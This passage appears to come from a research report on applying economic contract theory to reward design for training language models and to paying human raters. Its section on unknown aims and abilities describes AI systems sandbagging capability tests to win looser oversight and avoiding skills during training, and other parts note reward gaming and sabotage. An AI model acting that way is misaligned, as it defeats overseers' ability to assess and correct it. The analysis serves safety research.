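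Even the right incentives would not make the labels perfect, because the penalty for moving away from the starting policy also matters. Suppose half of the answers are reliable, and the starting policy labels 40% of these and 20% of the unreliable ones. The developer adjusts the price until half of all answers carry the label, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a label by $e^{(\text{gain}-\text{price})/\beta}$, which gives these illustrative results:

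| Gain from the label | True labels per 100 answers | False labels per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all answers | 31 | 19 |
| 0.2 higher on reliable answers | 41 | 9 |
| 0.15 higher on unreliable answers | 22 | 28 |

When the gains are equal, the reward favours neither true nor false labels, so the result depends on the starting policy. That policy labelled reliable answers more often, and the tendency remains after training.

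Standard training methods don't link rewards across tasks in this way. GRPO does something similar when it compares each reward with the average for its prompt, but the answers to one prompt don't affect the rewards for another. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 on one prompt become −1, 0 and 1, and so do rewards of 7, 8 and 9 on another. GRPO also doesn't limit how often the policy can use a label across prompts.

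If an undeserved label adds 0.2 to the reward on every prompt, labelled answers tend to score above their group's average on all 100 prompts, so training reinforces the label on every prompt. Once every answer has the label, it no longer affects how answers compare within a group, and training neither reinforces nor discourages it. Subtracting an average over the whole batch wouldn't create a quota on labels, because a labelled answer would still score 0.2 more than the same answer without the label.

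These papers support linking with theory, not by training language models. The proofs concern agents who understand the rules and choose their best strategy, and Fudenberg and Liang's AI system is also a player in a mathematical model. A direct experiment could train policies on questions with known answers, with and without a quota on confidence labels, and count the false labels. It would need to vary the true share of reliable answers while keeping the quota fixed, and to include a condition in which raters reward the label more on wrong answers, where the theory predicts that a quota will fail.

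## Other ways to set rewards for the trained system

Quotas and bundles connect separate tasks, but a developer can also change how a single answer is rewarded. Economists have studied many such changes for human workers, such as ranking workers against one another or hiding the criteria used to reward them. Some of these changes work only because workers dislike uncertainty, so they may have no effect on a trained policy.

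### Comparing answers

Suppose rater $i$ gives answer $j$ the score

$$s_{ij}=q_j+c_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $q_j$ is the answer's quality, $c_i$ is the rater's leniency (negative if she is harsh) and $e_{ij}$ is a random error. If she judges two answers, the difference between her scores is

$$s_{i1}-s_{i2}=(q_1-q_2)+(e_{i1}-e_{i2})$$

Rewards can also be based on a rater's comparison of two reviews. A rater who has never scored a review with a proof may not know whether such reviews deserve a 2 or a 4, but she may still be able to tell which of two is better. Her harshness or leniency cancels out in the comparison, even if nobody knows how harsh or lenient she is. This only works if the same rater judges both reviews. If a harsh rater takes 1 off the better review and a lenient rater adds 1 to a review that is worse by 1, the worse review comes out ahead by 1.

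Comparisons also have drawbacks. The random errors in the two scores add up, so their difference has twice the variance of a single score. A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad. Unless the comparisons include a fixed set of older answers, a policy's answers could all get worse without anyone noticing.

Many biases survive a comparison:

| Rater's bias | What happens when she compares two answers |
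|---|---|
| Harsh on everything | It cancels |
| Stretches or squeezes the scale | The order survives, but the size of the difference is wrong |
| Favours whichever answer comes first | It cancels only on average over both orders |
| Overrates an assured tone | It cancels only if both answers have the same tone |
| Marks down unfamiliar answers | It cancels only if both are equally unfamiliar |

The last two matter most for gaming, because a policy can change the tone and format of its answers.

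Comparing people can also remove ambiguity for the people being compared. In 2015 the economist Christian Kellner showed that if workers are neutral towards risk but averse to ambiguity, a tournament is among the employer's best contracts. An illustration shows why. Two workers each succeed with probability $p$ if they are careful and $p-0.2$ if they are careless, and they know only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If the employer pays 1 for each success, a maxmin worker values careful work at only 0.3. Suppose the employer instead pays 1 to whoever does better and tosses a coin if they tie. A worker with success probability $a$, facing a rival with probability $b$, then wins with probability

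$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$$

Two careful workers each have a 50% chance of winning the tournament, and one who becomes careless has a 40% chance, whatever $p$ is. If $p$ is really 0.6, the bonus for success costs the employer 0.6 per worker but is worth 0.3 to the worker. The tournament costs the employer 0.5 per worker and is worth 0.5 to the worker.

In Kellner's result, a tournament saves the employer money because workers would otherwise demand more pay for accepting unknown odds. This gives no reason to train policies by tournament, since a policy can't turn down its training and its objective includes no penalty for unknown odds. Comparisons are useful in training because they cancel the rater's severity.

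### Hidden and random criteria

A worker who knows which results count can neglect everything else. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer examined in 2018 whether an employer can prevent this by keeping secret how much each result counts. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for him. They found that secrecy leads to more balanced effort but exposes the worker to more risk.

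Suppose the worker has two hours, and a coin toss will decide which task pays 1 per hour. He gets 2 or nothing if he spends both hours on the easier task, and 1 for certain if he spends an hour on each. The average is 1 either way, so a risk-averse worker will balance his effort as long as the other task isn't much harder, while a risk-neutral worker will spend both hours on the easier task. A policy trained on average reward behaves like the risk-neutral worker, so secrecy alone would not balance its effort.

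Random checks can help a developer who can't check everything. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the developer can check only two per answer. If the developer always checks the same two, the policy can neglect the other eight. In the square-root model of effort, with the reward supplying 90% of the policy's motivation ($\lambda=0.9$), the policy would spend 96% of its effort on the two checked criteria. If the developer picks two at random each time, all ten carry the same average weight and the policy spreads its effort evenly. This works because the policy responds to averages, so it would work just as well if the policy knew the odds of each check.

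The cost is a noisier reward. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, give the variance of an average over $k$ tasks drawn from $N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores across tasks:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

For an answer that meets seven of ten criteria, the standard deviation of the score is 0.46 if the developer checks one criterion, 0.31 with two, 0.15 with five and zero with all ten. Checking fewer criteria therefore adds noise, and training needs more answers to average it out. Using the same two criteria for every answer to a prompt removes some of this noise, because no answer is then scored on harder criteria than the others.

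Truong and colleagues make a more ambitious claim for secrecy, about companies that train AI systems. In their model, an evaluator wants AI systems to do well on all the tasks that matter to society but knows only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, then a company trains a model, and then the evaluator tests it. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that is incomplete, the missing tasks could always be ones for which the company's best model is not the best for society. If the evaluator instead says it will draw one task from a private collection, the company does best by training for every task it thinks might be included. For example, a company that suspects the collection includes medical questions in Swahili will train for them, even if the evaluator has never thought of such questions.

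The guarantee depends on the company's beliefs. Let $B$ be the largest difference that the choice of model can make to performance on any task, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance, which measures how far the company's beliefs about the test are from the true importance of the tasks. Society's loss is then at most

$$4B\cdot\mathrm{TV}$$

The loss can't exceed $B$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/4.

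A policy in training does not meet the assumption about beliefs, because it learns from the rewards it receives. If the developer has no Swahili questions, no reward will depend on Swahili, and keeping the list of questions secret won't affect what the policy learns. A system that reasoned about what its evaluators might test could respond differently, but ordinary reward training doesn't require it to. Private tests are therefore better for disciplining developers than policies.

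Secrecy also becomes less effective as the company sees more tasks. Under the simplest assumptions in the paper, after a company has seen $m$ of $|F|$ equally possible tasks, society's loss is at most $4Bm/(m+|F|)$. With 400 tasks, this bound exceeds $B$ once the company has seen 134, so it limits the early damage but gives no useful limit in the long run.

Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds of testing. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI systems' results on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and gave the evaluator tasks that covered only four of them. When the evaluator kept drawing from the same tasks, the simulated company's model drifted further from what society wanted, and it drifted faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator kept adding tasks in neglected areas, the gap grew and then shrank. The simulated company follows the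 theory's rules, so these results don't show how real companies would respond.

### Deliberately ambiguous contracts

An employer can also leave the payment rule itself vague. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ambiguous Contracts* that vagueness can benefit the employer if the worker judges each action by the worst payment rule that might apply.

One of their examples can be restated in terms of code review. A reviewer can look only for security bugs or only for speed bugs, each at a cost of 0.25 and with a 50% chance of finding one. Or she can do a full review at a cost of 0.75, which always finds one bug, equally likely to be of either type. Finding a bug of either type is worth 2 to the employer.

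The best ordinary contract pays 1 for any bug. The reviewer nets 0.25 from either a full or a partial review, and the model assumes that she settles ties in the employer's favour. The employer keeps 1. If the employer instead promises 1.5 for one type of bug without saying which, a full review earns the reviewer 0.75 on average, whichever type it is. That just covers the cost of the review, and the employer keeps 1.25. The table shows the reviewer's average gain after costs.

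| What the reviewer does | Only security bugs pay | Only speed bugs pay | Worst case | Average of the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security only | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Speed only | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Full review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss between the two partial reviews | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A reviewer who fears the worst case avoids both partial reviews, so the employer can pay less for the full review. The gain can be much larger than in this example. With $n$ possible actions and no harmful outcomes, vagueness can multiply the employer's payoff by up to nearly $n-1$, though it brings no gain when there are only two actions.

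The bottom row of the table shows the limit of the method. A reviewer who tosses a coin between the two partial reviews gains 0.125 under either rule, so the full review no longer looks attractive. Dütting and colleagues proved more generally that if the worker can choose between actions at random, an ordinary contract gives both sides the same payoffs as any ambiguous one. Raiffa recommended the same strategy for Ellsberg's game, tossing a coin to choose the colour. Some economists doubt that a mental coin toss removes ambiguity for a person, so vague contracts might still influence people.

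A trained policy assigns probabilities to its possible answers, so it mixes by definition. Even without mixing, vagueness would fail if the policy is not averse to ambiguity. If a developer picks one of the two payment rules at random for each answer, training reinforces whatever earns most on average, and the last column shows that a partial review earns more than a full one. If the developer always uses the same secret rule, the policy can discover it by trial and error. If that rule rewards only security bugs, the policy would learn to look only for those and gain 0.50.

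### Could a policy be averse to ambiguity?

A developer could make a policy averse to ambiguity by training it to maximize its average reward under whichever of several reward models gives it the lowest average. But the policy could still hedge by randomizing among actions.

A language model might also pick up an aversion to unknown odds from human writing. It might prefer the Ellsberg urn with the known mixture because people do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites research in which GPT's choices often passed standard tests of consistency, and other work in which larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. Those findings support treating such systems as coherent decision makers, but coherent decision makers can differ in whether they avoid unknown odds.

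Asking a model about urns wouldn't show what it would learn in training either, because a model could describe itself as cautious and still learn whatever earns the most reward. A better experiment would be to train a policy on the code-review task under the two secret payment rules and observe whether it settles on partial or full reviews. If it settled on partial reviews, the aversion in its stated choices wouldn't help the developer.

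### Linear contracts and harmful actions

Employers can use vague contracts against workers, so workers may want a type of contract in which vagueness doesn't benefit the employer. Dütting and colleagues showed that a class of contracts has this property exactly when, for any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Contracts that pay a fixed share of output meet this condition. If the share might be 30% or 40%, the worst case for the worker is always 30%, so the employer may as well promise 30%.

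In 2015, Gabriel Carroll gave another reason for such linear contracts. In his model, the employer faces the ambiguity, because the worker may have options the employer hasn't thought of. The worker only has to maximize average pay minus cost, which is close to what a trained policy does.

Suppose the employer knows one thing the worker can do, which produces $y_0$ at cost $c_0$, and offers a share $\alpha$ of output. The worker will choose some other action, with output $y$ and cost $c\ge 0$, only if it is at least as good for them:

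$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[y]-c\;\ge\;\alpha y_0-c_0$$

Average output is therefore at least $(\alpha y_0-c_0)/\alpha$, and the employer keeps at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha y_0-c_0)$$

If the known action produces 10 at a cost of 1 and the worker's share is 40%, the employer is sure of at least 4.5. A bonus offers less protection. Suppose the employer pays 3 for any output of 5 or more, and the worker has a free way to produce exactly 5. The worker takes this shortcut, and the employer keeps 2 instead of 7. Under the 40% share, the worker would earn 2 from the shortcut and 3 from the known action, so they would choose the known action.

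Ordinary RLHF already uses a linear contract, since the reward rises one for one with the predicted score. Giving the policy only 40% of the score as reward would have the same effect as raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.25. So Carroll's argument is mostly a reason not to replace scores with bonuses. But the guarantee covers only measured output. If a policy finds an unforeseen way to inflate the measure, such as inventing evidence, a linear contract rewards the inflation in full.

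UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, points to another gap in applying Carroll's result to AI systems. The result assumes that no action could severely harm the employer, as corporate sabotage could, and AISI does not want to rule out such actions for AI systems. For example, an action might produce 50 nine times out of ten and lose 1,000 otherwise. A worker who gets 40% of gains but can't be paid less than zero would earn 18 on average, while the employer would lose 73.

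A developer could fix this example by giving negative rewards. If the policy receives 40% of the losses as well as the gains, its average reward is −22 and it avoids the action. This works only if the harm affects the reward. For example, code that exposes a password months later gets the same score during training as code that doesn't. AISI asks researchers to find the best mechanism for cases where lowering the chance of harm also makes a system less useful.

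### Coarse reward levels and second inspections

If raters can't tell a 3.4 from a 3.6, a developer might reward both equally by grouping scores into coarse levels. This prevents less gaming than it seems to. Suppose an assured tone adds 0.2 to every predicted score and the developer rounds scores to the nearest whole number. If the scores are spread evenly, the tone lifts one answer in five to the next level, so the average reward still rises by 0.2. If the scores cluster close to whole numbers, rounding removes the gain from tone, but it also removes the reward for a real improvement of 0.2.

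Limiting the reward's range helps more than rounding it. Suppose the reward model overrates one strange answer by 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training on the raw score raises the odds of that answer over an equally good one by a factor of about 22,000. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, the factor is at most about 7. The drawback is that improving an answer that already passes doesn't raise its reward, and if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, a method such as GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt.

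Coarse levels also reduce what a reward can correct. Bergemann and colleagues classify mechanisms by how precisely an evaluator can measure what the system did and the circumstances it faced. Rewards are useless if the evaluator can measure neither, and the designer can get the ideal result if it can measure both exactly. They refer to Koh's working paper *Proxy Reward Design* (2026) for the case where the evaluator can measure the action only coarsely and the circumstances not at all.

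Paying experts to inspect some answers a second time makes the rewards more accurate. Suppose a gamed answer gets 0.9 from an ordinary rater but deserves 0.2, while an honest answer gets the 0.7 it deserves. If an expert correctly rescores a share $z$ of answers and the new scores replace the old ones, the gamed answer gets $0.9-0.7z$ on average. This is less than the honest answer's 0.7 once $z$ is above 29%. If the developer also subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the expert finds gaming, inspecting 12% of answers is enough.

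The policy could also choose which answers get inspected. A maxmin rater scores the code review with an unfamiliar proof at 0.40. Suppose the policy can request an expert inspection, after which the answer earns 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, minus 0.1 for the inspection. Requesting one raises the expected reward when the answer's chance of being good is above 50%. A policy that can partly recognize its own sound proofs would learn to send those to the expert, so a request would itself be evidence that a proof is sound. But if a false, confident claim to have checked every step raises the rater's score to 0.60, the threshold rises to 70% and the policy has less reason to request an inspection.

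These are illustrative calculations, and they assume an expert who sees what the rater missed, for instance by running the code.

### Unknown aims and abilities

All the designs so far assume that the developer knows the system's goals and abilities. Bergemann and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, a system privately knows its preferences, the actions available to it and how much it will learn about the world. It first makes a "report", which can be any behaviour before deployment, such as its performance on a test. The designer has already committed to a rule that turns each report into a schedule of rewards for later actions, where a reward of minus infinity represents a ban.

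In the model, a capable system can pass every test that a weaker one can, and can also fail on purpose, but a weak system can't pass a test beyond its ability. The designer has to make honesty and obedience worthwhile together, because a system might underperform on a test to get looser rules and then misuse them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards can achieve this only if no cycle of swaps would benefit the system, a condition related to the one for quotas. The condition has to hold both for the system's choice of report and for its choice of action after each report.

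Their example of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, represents actions as numbers. The right action $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A system with bias $b$ prefers $\theta+b$, and a system with ability $c$ can't take an action above $c$. The designer sets a cap on actions, which could stand for a spending limit or access to tools. A higher cap lets the system respond when the right action is high, but it also lets the bias affect more of its actions. If the designer knows the bias, the best cap is $1-b$, or $c$ if that is lower.

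| Ability | Bias if stronger systems are worse aligned | Ideal cap | Bias if stronger systems are better aligned | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ideal caps work if stronger systems are better aligned, because the stronger system gains nothing by hiding its ability and the weaker one can't pass as stronger. Testing a system is then as good as knowing its true ability. If stronger systems are worse aligned, the ideal caps fail, because the stronger system would underperform to get a cap of 0.78 instead of 0.70. The designer's best option is then a single cap for all systems. If abilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75, and testing adds nothing.

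Tests of ability also can't help when all systems are equally able and differ only in their aims, since any system can claim any aim. A single cap is again best under a condition that limits the size of the biases, and uncertainty about the bias lowers that cap. If the bias is known to be 0.3, the best cap is 0.70. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the best cap falls to 0.64, even though the average bias is still 0.3.

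Developers should never treat a system more favorably because it scores lower on a test of ability. If they grade weak systems more leniently, or relax oversight of any system that fails a test for dangerous skills, they create an incentive to fail. A system doesn't have to understand this incentive to be shaped by it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain systems they catch misbehaving, those that misbehave only when oversight is weak will tend to remain.

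Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that systems can hide abilities. In some experiments, models did badly on tests of dangerous skills while keeping their general scores. In another, models avoided trying out a skill during reinforcement learning so that training could not reinforce it. The claim that systems can't fake abilities is weaker. A model that has memorized a leaked test looks more able than it is, and in the study by Wen and colleagues, trained models wrote programs that passed simple tests without being correct. The asymmetry between hiding and faking ability holds only for tests that a system can't game, which is a large assumption to make in addressing reward gaming.

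### When a biased judge sets the reward

If the designer knows the bias, a reward can remove it. Let the action be the confidence a system states and $\theta$ the confidence that its evidence justifies. The system loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$ when it states $a$, so on its own it overstates by $b$. Add the reward

$$r(a)=-2ba$$

and its best choice becomes exactly $\theta$. With a bias of 0.2, the designer subtracts 0.4 for each unit of stated confidence and never needs to know what level is justified. If the designer's estimate of the bias is off by 0.05, the system stays off by 0.05.

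The designer may have to rely on someone else for that estimate. In another example from the same paper, a weaker judge sees the strong system's bias but has a bias of its own, $w$. The judge can have one of three powers: it can either approve the system or replace its output with a fixed answer, it can choose which actions the system may take, or it can set the system's rewards. A judge who sets the rewards makes the system choose $\theta+w$, which replaces the system's bias with the judge's.

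Which power is best depends on how likely the strong system is to be biased. Suppose the judge's bias is 0.1, and the strong system's is 0.3 with probability $p$ and otherwise zero. The formulas in the paper give these results:

| Chance that the strong system is biased | Best power to give the judge |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Approve or reject |
| About 9% to 12% | Choose the permitted actions |
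| Above about 12% | Set the rewards |

Of these roles, supplying rewards gives human raters and AI judges the most influence over the policy, so the policy learns their biases in full. This is worth accepting only when the policy would be worse without their rewards.

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward schedules that removes both biases if the designer knows a limit on the judge's bias. The schedules include traps, which are extreme actions that the strong system would choose only if the judge misreported the system's bias. The resulting damage deters the judge from misreporting. This assumes that the judge measures the system's bias perfectly. Suppose an honest judge underestimates it by 0.05, and the trap is an action of 1.6. The average loss is then about nine times the loss from the same mistake without the trap. Raters who are unsure of their judgments will make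 such mistakes often. Some scales also have no suitable trap, because their values can't be that extreme. Confidence, for example, can't exceed 100%.

A designer who knows neither of two systems' biases can sometimes reduce their errors by making each system's reward depend on the other's answer. In the simplest version, the biases are equal and opposite, and each system loses reward when their answers differ. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3 and a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference, both systems end up within 0.03 of the right answer. More generally, the designer has to know how the two biases are related. If both biases are 0.3, the systems give the same answer, so they receive no penalty and are both wrong by 0.3. Policies trained on the same raters' scores are more likely to have the same bias than opposite ones.

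## How the raters themselves are paid and checked

A company can't see how carefully its raters read, so it may tie their pay to a check of their labels. An uncertain rater then has a reason to think about which label will pass the check as well as which one is right.

### Paying for agreement

A simple check compares the rater's label with a reference label she can't see, such as another rater's. Suppose each match earns her $1, and she has to label a code review "good" or "bad". She has noticed a possible flaw and thinks there is a 70% chance that the review is bad. She expects other raters to call a good review "good" 90% of the time and a bad one "good" 40% of the time, because many of them miss flaws like this. The chance that the reference label is "good" is then

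$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$$

A rater who thinks a review is probably bad expects to earn 55 cents for reporting "good" and only 45 cents for reporting "bad". "Bad" pays more only if she is over 80% sure of the flaw, so tentative objections disappear from the data. The problem can get worse if other raters hold back too. Once they call 60% of bad reviews "good", "good" pays more even for a rater who is certain that the review is bad.

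Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, note the same drift towards popular answers. They propose paying less for a match on an answer if pairs of raters often agree on it across all the tasks. For example, if a match on "bad" earned $1.50 and a match on "good" still earned $1, the rater would expect to earn 67.5 cents by answering "bad". She would report the flaw once she was 60% sure of it.

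Kamble and colleagues proved that with enough tasks, no rater gains by being the only one to lie, even if each rater does only one task. But they assume that everyone's honest answer to a question comes from the same distribution. This assumption fits questions like whether a handyman arrived on time better than questions like whether someone liked a film. For questions of taste, they suggest using preliminary questions to sort people into more uniform groups.

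### Hidden test questions

A company can also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give two criteria for choosing these questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answers should be clear, because a careful rater may fail a question that divides people. The questions should also look like the ordinary ones, or raters could save their effort for the tests. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred such questions.

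Another paper by much of the same group explains why close calls make poor tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges a comparison carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. If an expert judges the same comparison, their choices match with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2},\qquad c=\mathbb{E}\big[4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)\big]$$

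Here $p$ is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, $p_e$ is the same probability for the expert, and the average is over comparisons. If both probabilities are 0.6, $c$ is 0.04, and a rater who is always careful matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random.

As an alternative, the paper proposes showing raters some comparisons twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. The same formula applies with $c=1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a rater has to guess even when she is careful. The table gives rough estimates of how many checks a company would need to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, if the gap between their match rates must be twice the standard error.

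| Type of check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close calls ($p=p_e=0.6$) | 52.0% | 51.6% | About 62,000 |
| Expert, clear cases ($p=p_e=0.95$) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 90 |
| Repeats, $\delta=0.02$ | 99.0% | 89.2% | About 40 |
| Repeats, $\delta=0.64$ | 68.0% | 64.4% | About 700 |

Real datasets mix clear cases with close calls. On three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 expert checks per rater to be reasonably reliable. A company with enough expert time for that could have the experts do the rating instead.

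Repeats look much cheaper if $\delta$ is small, but $\delta$ may not be small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice again in only 68% of comparisons three days later. If they were all paying full attention, $\delta$ was 0.64, the value in the bottom row.

Repeats also fail to distinguish a careful rater who is torn between two answers from one who never reads, because both contradict themselves half the time. The careful rater could protect her pay by adopting a fixed rule, such as always choosing the more confident-sounding answer. A rater who followed that rule and ignored everything else would pass every repeat. The model does not cover this case because its careless raters pick at random.

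### How large a bonus

For a rater who cares only about average pay, Liu and colleagues calculate the bonus from the strength of the check. Let $E(\eta)$ be her cost of taking care and $\eta^*$ the level of care the company wants. The company pays a base amount plus $b$ times the share of checks she passes, with

$$b=\frac{2E'(\eta^*)}{c}$$

where $E'$ is the cost of a little more care. Suppose a batch of work costs her $20\eta^2$ dollars in effort, the company wants $\eta^*=0.9$, and she could earn $100 elsewhere. With clear test questions ($c=0.81$), $b$ is about $89 and the base is about $39. With close calls ($c=0.04$), $b$ is $1,800 and the base is about minus $816, so she would owe the company money before she started. Her average pay is $116 in both cases.

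If raters dislike risk, the company also has to compensate them for the randomness in their pay. Liu and colleagues measured how far the company's payoff falls short of what it could achieve if it saw each rater's care directly. With $n$ checks, this shortfall shrinks like $1/n$ when pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, but only like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with a single pass/fail bonus. Going from 25 checks to 100 therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, and to about 42% under the pass/fail bonus. The pass/fail bonus does worse because a rater who would pass easily can take less care until passing is no longer assured.

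### The experiment on Prolific

To test their golden questions, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Each rater chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. Raters earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right. Half of them saw golden questions that looked like the other comparisons, while the other half saw the same questions with a note on which answer to select. The table shows the raters' accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

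| Golden questions | Raters who passed both | Raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Carried a visible note | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question helped separate more accurate raters from less accurate ones. The disguised questions did so somewhat better, though with 45 raters per group the difference could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every rater could earn it. The seven other comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the result may not hold for doubtful ones.

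A reward model chose the comparisons it was most certain about as the golden questions. This method is cheap, and on most of six preference datasets, such a model agreed with the recorded preference over 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about. But if the model has learned raters' taste for an assured tone, it may choose questions on which the assured answer is wrongly counted as correct. A rater who rightly preferred the other answer would then lose her bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the questions, which helps if the experts don't make the same mistake.

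Raters may also pass checks by asking a chatbot, since questions that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a language model. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) write in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that people on data collection platforms already use language models to work faster. They argue that relying on bonuses and tighter control can make this worse by weakening people's own interest in the task. As evidence, they cite a 1973 experiment in which preschool children who expected a reward for drawing later chose to draw less than other children. But professional rating is very different from preschool drawing, and Santy and colleagues also cite studies that link higher pay to better work.

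### Subtracting blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to pay for agreement without rewarding raters who give the same label to everything. Their method is a form of peer prediction and uses each rater's labels on several tasks:

1. Two raters label the same review. The company sets $A=1$ if their labels match and $A=0$ if they don't.
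2. The company looks at other reviews, using different ones for each rater, and works out the shares $h_1$ and $h_2$ that each of them labelled "good".
3. It calculates how often the two would match if they picked labels at random with those shares: $B=h_1h_2+(1-h_1)(1-h_2)$.
4. It pays the first rater a fixed amount times $A-B$.

Suppose 80% of reviews are good, and a rater who reads carefully judges 80% of them correctly. She then labels 68% of all reviews "good". The table shows the average results for a rater whose partner is careful and honest.

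| What the rater does | Average match, $A$ | Expected match, $B$ | Score, $A-B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Always says "good" | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 |
| Always says "bad" | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Reads and reports the opposite | 0.320 | 0.435 | −0.115 |

If raters were paid only for agreement, the honest rater and the one who always says "good" would earn the same. Subtracting $B$ reduces the latter's earnings to zero. If both raters always say "good", they agree every time, but $B$ is also 1, so the score is still zero.

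The fixed amount must cover the cost of reading. If reading a review costs the rater 20 cents, the amount must be above $1.74. The required amount rises steeply when nearly all reviews deserve the same label. If 98% are good, the honest score falls to 0.014 and the amount must be about $14.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. The company doesn't need to know the true labels or each rater's ability, but the proof covers only tasks with two possible labels. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a related scheme for the comparisons used in RLHF, in which each person judges a single pair. It assumes a regularity in people's preferences, so that if 70% prefer X to Y and 60% prefer Y to Z, for example, at least 70% prefer X to Z. Researchers have also used peer prediction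 to rank language models, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026).

Collusion can defeat the scheme. Suppose raters agree to call a review "good" whenever it has an assured tone, and half of all reviews do. Their labels always match, $B$ is 0.5, and each rater scores 0.5, more than four times the honest score. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that raters don't know who their partners are. But raters can use the same visible feature without any contact. If they paste the reviews into the same chatbot, their labels will share its quirks.

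A shared bias has the same effect even if everyone is honest. If raters sincerely mistake a confident tone for quality, they too score 0.5. Suppose tone is unrelated to quality and one rater judges every review correctly. She matches the others half the time, which is also what $B$ predicts, so she earns nothing and would have a financial reason to start attending to tone.

### Confidence, ties and abstention

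A company could ask raters how sure they are and pay them according to a proper scoring rule, under which a rater maximizes her average pay by reporting her true probability. Kamble and colleagues recommend such rules when the company can verify some of the answers. One example pays $1-(1-r)^2$ if the review turns out to be good and $1-r^2$ if it turns out to be bad, where $r$ is the reported probability that it is good. If the rater's own probability is $q$, her expected pay is

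$$1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2$$

Only the last term depends on her report, and it costs her nothing when $r=q$. The payments in Wen and colleagues' programming task lacked this property and encouraged raters to overstate their confidence.

Ambiguity aversion breaks the rule because the rater no longer has a single $q$. For example, the review with an unfamiliar proof has somewhere from a 40% to a 90% chance of being good. If a maxmin rater reports the midpoint, 65%, her expected pay could be as low as 0.70. If she reports 50%, she gets 0.75 whether the review is good or bad, and no other report has a better worst case. She would also report 50% if her range were 10% to 60%, so the company couldn't tell a promising review from a doubtful one. With a range from 60% to 90%, she would report 60%. Paying in lottery tickets, a common way to cancel out risk aversion, wouldn't change these reports.

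A button marked "can't tell" raises similar problems. Suppose a correct label earns $1 and pressing the button earns 45 cents. A neutral rater never presses it, because guessing earns at least 50 cents on average. For the review with the proof, a maxmin rater values "good" at 40 cents and "bad" at 10 cents, so she presses the button. If many raters do this, the reward model gets few labels for the answers whose scores are most uncertain, unless the company sends those answers to experts.

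Paying too much for abstentions also discourages reading. If a correct label pays $1 and reading costs the rater 20 cents, even a perfect rater nets only 80 cents per label, so anyone offered more than that to abstain would do best to abstain without reading.

A "tie" button needs to be separate from a "can't judge" button, so that equally good answers can be told apart from answers the rater couldn't judge. But if raters are paid for agreeing with each other, they could all earn full pay by calling every pair a tie.

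### Paying for one decision at random

To save money on checking, a company might verify one randomly chosen label from a batch and base the rater's pay on that. Economists often pay experiment participants this way. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested how this payment method affects choices under ambiguity.

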